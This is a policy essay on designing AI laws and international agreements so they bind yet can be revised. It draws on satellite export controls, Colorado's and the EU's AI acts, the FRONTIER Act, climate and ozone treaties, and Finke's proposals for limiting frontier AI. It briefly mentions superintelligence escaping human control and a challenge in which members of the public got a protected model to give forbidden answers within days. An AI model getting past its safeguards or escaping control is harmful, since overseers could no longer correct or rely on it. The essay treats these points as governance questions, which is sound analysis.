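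People disputed early on how much of this the law caused. In 2001 the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) makes a fuller case against blaming the law. The dot-com crash bankrupted several American space companies just after the rules changed. The US share of manufacturing revenue was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the arms rules still applied. By then Alcatel's successor had dropped its ITAR-free line, whose most successful model turned out to have contained American parts.

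Contrary to the simplest version of the industry's account, the new rules can't explain most of the fall in the American share from 63% to 52%. Companies record revenue from a satellite at launch, typically 20 to 30 months after the order, so most of the orders behind the 1999–2001 figures were placed before the rules began. Many of the satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were also ordered under the earlier arms controls, so the high American share in those years was partly won under strict rules.

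The size of the fall in the US share of launches also depends on whether low-orbit satellites are included. The share fell by 19 percentage points with them and by 10 without them. American companies built most of the satellites for several large low-orbit networks launched in the late 1990s.

American companies probably lost some orders because of the law, especially from friendly countries that disliked waiting for permission. Showing that the law caused most of the decline is much harder. The companies that reported lost sales also had an interest in looser rules.

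The rule was very slow to change, whatever damage it did. The 2007 study had recommended reviewing the rules often and reconsidering restrictions on sales to allies. In its defence act for 2010, Congress asked for a security assessment. The Defense and State Departments delivered their final report in April 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. They found that many satellites and parts had become less important to national security over the previous 15 years and that the Commerce Department could safely control them.

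President Obama signed the defence act for 2013 on 2 January 2013. The act repealed the 1998 provision and let him move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, subject to restrictions, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The executive branch took another 16 months to publish the new regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) announced in May 2014 and which took effect that November. The repeal came just over 14 years after the original provision, and the full change took 16 years.

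Concern about China was probably a bigger obstacle to reform than the lack of a bill, since the yearly defence act gave Congress many chances to amend the rule. Hoffner argues that reform became politically possible because it kept the ban on sales to China. Members could then help companies sell to allies without appearing to help a rival.

The former congressman Todd Tiahrt, writing in Townhall, warns that the AI chip bills now attached to the defence bill could repeat this mistake. The comparison is partly fair because Congress would again be putting technical export rules into a statute. But the June text of the main chip bill would let Commerce revise its definition of a restricted chip after 24 months. That could still be slow for AI hardware, but it is far quicker than waiting for Congress to reconsider its satellite rules.

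### Colorado changes its mind

In May 2024 Colorado passed what many lawyers called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It covered systems it classed as high-risk, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess a system's likely effects and run a programme to manage its risks.

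Governor Jared Polis signed the act but immediately asked legislators to revisit it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and instead moved the start date from 1 February to June 2026, as Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement* recounts. That autumn Polis convened a working group, whose proposals the legislature later adopted with few changes. The state also faced a federal lawsuit over the act and pressure from the Trump administration, which wanted to limit state regulation of AI.

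On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable.

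Some parts became stricter. The new law explicitly protects employees and job applicants, and it stops companies from using contracts to pass on liability for their own discrimination. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) explains that the law also has no exemption for small businesses and no safe harbour for companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that companies may keep using such frameworks because they will need to explain their decisions and show they took care.

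That is plausible for a large bank with an experienced legal department. Still, the 2024 act required companies to look for problems before anyone was harmed, whereas much of the new act applies after a decision has gone against someone. A similar change to a frontier AI law would keep incident reports but remove testing before release, which would be a serious loss for dangers that are hard to reverse.

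Colorado legislators replaced the state's AI act within two years, before it applied to any company, so the case is poor evidence that AI laws are hard to revise. But it doesn't show that an established AI law would be as easy to change, because few companies had yet built their business around complying.

### The EU delays and adds

The European Union also revised its AI Act before some of the act's main duties began. Like Colorado's first act, the AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems. These duties were to apply from August 2026 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. EU negotiators reached agreement in May 2026.

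The amending act entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of those duties would have applied. It delayed the first group of duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

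The EU changed its law about eight months after the Commission proposed the change, although the European Parliament and the member governments both had to approve it. A known deadline probably helped, because without the change the duties would have begun before companies had usable standards. The American satellite rule had no such deadline, and Congress could leave it unchanged year after year.

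Enforcing the original dates might have made companies spend heavily on guesswork and done little for safety, because they can hardly follow standards that don't exist. But companies that expect another extension after this delay have less reason to prepare, so they may be no readier in 2027. Companies that prepared on time have also spent money that the delay let their slower competitors put off spending.

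The act did not postpone the Commission's new enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Those powers matter more to an international safety agreement than rules on hiring software, because they cover the kind of model most likely to cause an incident abroad.

### What loosening does to a partner's trust

In both places, the revisions reduced or delayed the most burdensome duties, and their additions were narrower. But two revisions are a small sample, and the politics may be changing. The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 came after Colorado had replaced its law, and the incoming Democratic majority in Congress may want stricter rules than its predecessor. Revisions seem to follow recent events and the interests of whoever holds power, and either could make the next revision stricter.

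A foreign government will still notice whether revisions tend to loosen or tighten the rules. Suppose a Chinese official thinks it equally likely that American legislators revise AI laws mainly in response to evidence or mainly under pressure from industry. He expects half of their revisions to loosen the rules if they respond mainly to evidence, and nine in ten if they respond mainly to industry. After two revisions that both loosen the rules, he should put the chance that industry pressure is the main cause at 76%. After one that loosens them and one that tightens them, he should put it at 26%.

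Tightening a law once can do much to restore a partner's trust, if the change concerns something the partner cares about. The EU's bans on abusive images might reassure parents, but a Chinese official would learn little from them about whether Europe would stop a dangerous training run.

Loosening a rule also doesn't necessarily break a promise. No foreign government seems to have given anything in return for Colorado's impact assessments. But if China had admitted inspectors in return for an American testing law, even a sensible delay to that law could look like cheating, because American officials would know far more than Chinese ones about whether the delay was needed. The United States could reduce that suspicion by explaining the evidence for the delay to China before Congress voted, or by offering something in return.

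Colorado and the EU both changed legal duties that had not yet taken effect, when few people had a stake in keeping them. A partner should therefore trust a duty that begins in two years less than one that companies already follow. China, for example, might reasonably wait to admit inspectors until American developers had begun their tests.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill would try to prevent this kind of erosion by making its ban on superintelligence permanent. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the most advanced systems would need federal approval before release once the bill's pause on advanced development ended. It also reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could also order companies to disconnect, modify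 or disable a dangerous system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The ban would be harder to revise than the pause. The pause would end once the department was running and had its rules in place, so officials could adjust much of what followed. Only another act of Congress could lift the ban, and even that couldn't restore any company dissolved for breaking the law or any superintelligence destroyed under the department's supervision.

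The bill's supporters want the ban to be hard for a future majority to lift because they believe that a superintelligence could escape human control and that nobody could undo the mistake. Opponents who expect superintelligence to cure diseases, or fear that China will build it first, think a ban that lasts too long is the greater danger.

The definition of superintelligence is especially important if the ban is permanent, and accounts of it differ. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the sponsors' announcement, which defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary that also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could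 easily be modified to do so. This second definition would cover far more systems. A definition that was too broad would quickly create opponents, as Jacobs and Weaver's account predicts, and might undo the whole ban.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence abroad and to use tools such as export controls to prevent its development. A ban at home would make an American offer more believable, because Chinese officials would see the United States giving up the technology first. But it would leave American negotiators with less to bargain with. They could not offer to stop building superintelligence if China did the same, since American law would already forbid it. They also could not credibly threaten to resume if China refused, unless Congress seemed ready to repeal the ban.

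Whether the United States would sacrifice much by giving up the threat to build superintelligence depends on what it would otherwise do. If superintelligence would be disastrous no matter who built it, the threat is a poor bargaining tool, and the United States would lose little by giving it up. If the country that built it first could control it, an unconditional American ban might encourage China to keep developing it. A ban that Congress had to reconsider if China started a large project would give China a reason not to start one, but it would also give American companies a reason to exaggerate what China was doing.

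Sanders and Casar's bill to ban AI superintelligence was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. They said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats have since won both, but Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, since he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

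If Congress overrode Trump's veto, China would have to judge whether a president who opposed a permanent law would enforce it. Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores, despite a law against carrying it, once the Justice Department promised not to punish them. AI executives facing 20 years in prison might be more careful about relying on such a promise, since a later administration could still prosecute them, though Trump could pardon them before he left office.

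## Ways to write laws that bind and can still be changed

Legislators who pass an AI safety law can also decide how it will change. They can give it an end date, let an official adjust its numbers, have independent experts review it, or let a government suspend its duties in an emergency. Each option gives someone power over the country's commitment. A foreign partner will want to know who holds that power, what evidence they need before using it, and whether anyone abroad would notice if they did.

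### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but only for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) presented the end date as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged on this issue".

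The three-year term probably reflected politics too. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws, even after a compromise cut it from ten years to five, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Three years still didn't satisfy critics such as Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

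The draft's federal duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress had passed such a law in 2027, a Chinese government relying on those audits would have needed the Congress elected in 2028 to renew them.

The hurdles that protect a permanent statute from repeal make an expiring one harder to keep, because its supporters must clear them again at each renewal. If a permanent law had a 1% chance of repeal each year, about the rate at which Congress has ended young programmes, it would have a 91% chance of lasting nine years. A law that expired every three years, with a 90% chance of renewal each time, would have only a 73% chance of continuing past its ninth year.

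In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 sites with dangerous chemicals to guard them against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired that month. The government could no longer enforce the sites' security plans or check their new employees against its terrorist watchlist. Two years later, Congress had still not revived the programme.

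The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, as the government shut down. Congress restored it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. Roll Call attributes the lack of a long renewal partly to political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have extended the act by about nine years, through fiscal year 2035, while its limit on state laws would have lasted three years.

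One determined senator or an unrelated budget dispute was enough to make these two laws lapse, without any finding that they had failed. A partner can at least see the end date in advance and watch the vote, so it gets more warning than it would if a president quietly stopped enforcing a permanent law.

Congress could reduce the risk by letting only the details expire. A testing law might make the duty to test permanent but replace its detailed requirements with a strict default if Congress did not update them within three years. Developers who disliked the default would have a reason to press for a vote. But Congress might still fail to act, and a default that nobody had meant to use would take effect.

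### The FRONTIER Act's changing approach to state laws

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into smaller bills because, as Saxena explains, a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft's rules for the most capable models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This restriction is narrower than the draft's, but it drops the three-year limit and has no end date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois among the act's targets.

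Trahan's reworked version would override only weaker state laws, an approach she called "floor preemption" in a summary on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by the end of November. It also raises the question of whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of state rules it wants to escape.

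Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days. If a state had the shorter deadline but covered fewer kinds of incident, a court might have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

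A foreign partner has reason to prefer the floor, because it would let states respond with their own rules if a later administration weakened the federal ones on incident reporting. The July bill would prevent this. California's rules alone would cover most of the leading American developers, but the partner would have no agreement with California, which could change its law at any time.

### Fixed duties and changeable methods

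Under the FRONTIER Act, a better safety test could replace an old one without a vote in Congress, because the Act doesn't name a particular test. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants for a licence would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if a verifier's methods became obsolete. Each year, the Under Secretary would also review the minimum rules for companies' own safety plans.

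The standard that verifiers apply is much vaguer. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Without any change to the statute, an Under Secretary who expected enormous benefits could license verifiers who tolerate great danger. China would have particular reason to object, since an American model's benefits might go mostly to Americans while an accident could harm people anywhere.

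The bill does more to protect against a president who refuses to enforce it, as Trump refused to enforce the TikTok law. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A hostile administration could still obstruct them somewhat, because a state's case over a breach of the verification rules has to wait when the federal government sues over the same breach. The state could resume its case if the federal one ended without a binding decision, but the administration might prevent that by settling for a small fine in a form that binds the courts.

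The bill's emergency orders would expire quickly, and only the US Attorney General could enforce them. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for at most 45 days and could not repeat it on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new written finding that the catastrophic risk is still imminent. These limits would protect developers from an official who forgets to lift a model's suspension or never meant to lift it.

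They also limit what a president could promise. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an order lapsed, the president could not use an older emergency law for the same purpose. The Secretary must publish final orders, with some redactions, but need not publish provisional ones, so Chinese officials might not learn of an order for its first few weeks unless Washington told them through the incident channel.

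### Thresholds that officials can change

A delegated threshold is a number in a law that a named body may change without a new act. The EU, California and the FRONTIER Act each set a threshold for training computation, but they give officials different degrees of control over it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can raise or lower this threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. They can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. Because a single number will misclassify some models, the Commission may designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a developer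 may argue that a model above it is harmless.

A partner can follow this process because the EU publishes the changes. Its weakness is that a change takes effect unless someone objects, so the Commission could raise the threshold under pressure from industry, or as part of a trade deal, without any elected politician having to vote for it.

California's incident reporting law, SB 53, gives officials much less power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have had the American testing center make similar recommendations from 2028. Legislators can ignore this advice, but getting it every year makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know a number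 was out of date.

The FRONTIER Act also sets its initial threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary would have to review the figure at least every two years, publish the conclusion, and give at least 180 days' notice of any change. The Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, even though it is meant to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

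Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that can break into banks' networks. The Under Secretary could not bring that model under the act. The Secretary could not use the emergency power against it either, because that power applies only to models above the threshold.

Raising the threshold will sometimes be right, since cheaper chips will push many ordinary models past it. And because the Under Secretary can't lower it, small companies know that an official can't suddenly regulate them. For a foreign partner, though, this means the Under Secretary can narrow the law's coverage alone, while expanding it takes a vote in Congress. It would be better for the partner if the Under Secretary could raise or lower the threshold, with a longer wait before any increase took effect.

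### Britain's Climate Change Act

Outside experts can also make it harder for a government to pretend that the evidence supports its plans. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. It requires the government to set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for every five-year period, about 12 years in advance. An independent committee advises on each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and ministers have to reply.

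A minister can change the 2050 target without a new act, but only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. The minister must first get the committee's advice, and both houses of Parliament must approve. The government used this power in 2019. The committee recommended cutting net emissions to zero on 2 May, the House of Commons approved the change on 24 June without a formal vote, and it became law three days later. The process took eight weeks, while Congress took 14 years to let the president move satellites off the arms list.

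Parliament could approve a weaker target in the same way, but the public would already have seen the committee's advice. The courts have also given the act some force. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful. Britain's aid act, by contrast, rules out such legal challenges.

The Climate Change Act passed with support from all the main parties and only a handful of MPs against. But in October 2025 the Conservatives, who were in government when Parliament adopted the net-zero target, promised to repeal the act if they returned to power. Reform UK also wants to abandon the target. The act makes it awkward for a government to miss a goal it accepts, but it can't stop a majority that rejects the goal from repealing it. The next election is due by August 2029, so a country relying on Britain's climate promises has some warning.

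An AI version would need a much faster timetable. Five-year limits set 12 years ahead suit power stations, which last for decades, but a testing requirement might need review every year. Its experts would also depend on companies for evidence. Anyone can check a country's emissions statistics, but advice on an unreleased model might contain so many trade secrets and security details that a foreign partner would be allowed to read only the conclusion.

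### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Governments can build a similar process into a treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can speed up the cuts for any chemical it already covers by agreeing on an adjustment, which binds every member six months after formal notice, without new ratification. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. Scientific and technical panels assess the evidence at least every four years.

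The protocol originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals is harder because each country has to ratify an amendment. The members agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs, but the US Senate didn't give its consent until 2022.

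The Clean Air Act helps put the adjustments into effect in the United States by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its own schedule when the protocol's members adopt a faster one. Without that requirement, American courts might not enforce the faster schedule. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat another kind of decision by the members, about exemptions for a pesticide, as binding American law. If Congress wanted a joint body to be able to update an AI agreement, it would be wise to say so in the implementing statute.

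The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, and in an agreement between only two countries, each would have a veto over every adjustment. New START is a more realistic precedent. It let a joint American and Russian commission change technical details, such as inspection procedures, without ratification, as long as the changes didn't affect substantive rights or duties. An AI commission with the same powers could update the list of reportable incidents or approved monitoring devices, but it couldn't raise a limit on training. The commission would stop working if either side refused to meet, as Russia did with the New START commission in late 2022.

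### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government suspend a duty temporarily without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained in 2001 why such clauses can make trade agreements last longer. Governments sign without knowing how much pressure they will later face from industries that want protection. If the pressure becomes extreme, a government with no lawful way out will break the agreement. As with the exit from the testing rule, using the clause has to carry a penalty.

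Suppose a government values an agreement's future at 40 points, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. In most years it would gain only 5 points by breaking it, so it complies. But each year there is a one in ten chance that an industry comes close to collapse, and breaking the agreement would then gain 60. Without an escape clause, the government breaks the agreement the first time this happens, so the agreement has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten years. If the government can instead suspend its duties for a penalty of 20, it gains 60, loses 20 and keeps the 40, which leaves it with 80 rather than 60. With any penalty between 5 and 40, it would use the clause only in a crisis and would never break the agreement.

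World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict imports temporarily when a surge seriously harms an industry. In March 2002, President Bush used this exception to impose tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The WTO ruled that the tariffs didn't meet its conditions, and the EU threatened to retaliate against politically sensitive American exports. Bush removed the tariffs in December 2003, before their planned three years were up. The exception was open to abuse, but other countries could see the tariffs, challenge them before judges and penalize the US for keeping them.

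Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested in 2008 whether this kind of flexibility leads to deeper cooperation. They compared countries with and without a working antidumping law, which lets a government put extra duties on imports it considers unfairly cheap. Countries with such a law were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter legal limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

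However, countries may pass antidumping laws because they already plan to open their markets. Kucik and Reinhardt used statistical methods to correct for this, so their conclusion depends on how well those methods work. Their conclusion also supports flexibility more than it supports making governments give up a lot to use it, because a government that imposes antidumping duties doesn't have to compensate the exporting country.

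The evidence from trade may not carry over to the most important AI promises. Trade can largely recover when a government lifts a steel tariff, but if a government suspends a limit on training for six months, its companies can finish a model that will still exist when the limit returns. A temporary escape from a training limit could therefore do nearly as much damage as leaving the agreement permanently. Escape clauses suit duties that a government can resume without much lasting harm, such as a schedule of inspections.

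### Deciding when to relax a limit on AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how governments should decide when to relax such a limit. Finke imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap the computation used to train an AI model, and raising the cap in stages as AI becomes safer to develop. He assumes the countries can't physically stop one another, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation. Some countries outside the agreement might also be able to develop advanced AI.

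The table shows the exit terms of the main treaties he reviews.

| Treaty | Duration | Terms for leaving | Who has used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | United States |
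| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |
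| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |

These treaties mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. None specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. An AI agreement needs such a condition, because a permanent limit would give up the benefits of advanced AI even after the AI became safe.

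Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to game it. Everyone should be able to verify whether it has been met. It should leave governments enough sovereignty that they don't feel driven to cheat, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, because he assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His ratings are as follows.

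| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written in advance | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
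| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later by a new body | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date for a limit on AI training is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final years preparing to race once the limit ended. If the limit ended after a period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep it would be tempted to cause an incident. Safe operation under the limit would also reveal little about how models trained without it would behave. And if the limit could end only once a particular country joined a global project, that country could keep it in force by staying out.

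Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a limit, but the hardest to write down. Finke describes a test in which people tried to get forbidden answers from a protected AI model. In about 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit based on the first result would have done so too soon.

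He therefore recommends fixing the limit now and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He takes the idea from the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed in 1985 to do research and in 1987 to make binding cuts. He reverses the order because AI advances too fast to wait for the research.

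The plan puts off the hardest problem, so Finke can't rate its accuracy, the criterion he considers most important. Like a sunset clause, it also lets a government that wants the limit to end reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of countries approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely, but that would not help if the United States or China refused. A stronger version would keep the limit in place until the two sides agreed on conditions, though they might then refuse to sign at all.

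### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a giant data centre takes 12 months, but one company has finished a frontier facility in about four. With a longer notice period, the members might still be barred from training larger models when the outsider overtook them. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about seven in ten required at least four months' notice.

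Even on these assumptions, if the members took two months to discover the construction, their notice period would end two months after the outsider could begin training. But a much shorter notice period would leave the other members little time to respond to a country leaving in bad faith. Better monitoring of chip sales would help with both problems, because the members could spot the outsider earlier and so could accept a longer notice period.

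Domestic law could also make the notice period meaningless. If Congress had written the training limit into a statute, the president could leave the agreement in four months, but American companies would still have to obey the limit until Congress repealed it. Even the EU's unusually quick revision of its AI Act took eight months.

Congress could avoid this by making the limit end when the United States left the agreement, as routine inspections would under the chemical weapons act. To keep some control, Congress might require its own approval before any American notice of withdrawal took effect. In December 2023 it similarly barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though nobody has tested that law in court. An approval requirement would reassure China that an impulsive president could not withdraw alone, but getting approval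 might take longer than the four months.

### Whether exits weaken the promise

An obvious objection to all these devices is that a partner can rely on a promise only until someone uses one of them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A vague phrase such as "extraordinary events" lets each government decide when it may leave. Finke shares some of this concern and says he would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that example is doubtful because Japan ended the treaty lawfully, giving notice in 1934, as soon as its terms allowed.

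Defenders of exits reply that without them, governments would refuse to sign or would break their word. Under the general law of treaties, a country usually can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless all parties consent. But Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the Charter has no exit clause, and returned the next year. Kucik and Reinhardt's results support the claim that flexibility encourages governments to promise more, at least in trade.

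The history of biological weapons counts against part of this reply. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, but it stayed in and secretly ran a huge weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Leaving would have alerted its rivals, and the convention had no inspectors to catch it cheating. A government will find a lawful exit attractive only if it expects to be caught cheating.

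The value of an exit clause therefore depends on the inspections that accompany it. If the United States and China could monitor each other's large data centres, a notice period would give each of them months of warning instead of a sudden breach. Without monitoring, an exit clause would do little to prevent cheating. A duty to report incidents needs an exit clause less than a training limit does, because neither country would fall behind by continuing to report break-ins. The two governments could reasonably agree to a short notice period for leaving the training limit and a much longer one for ending the duty to report.
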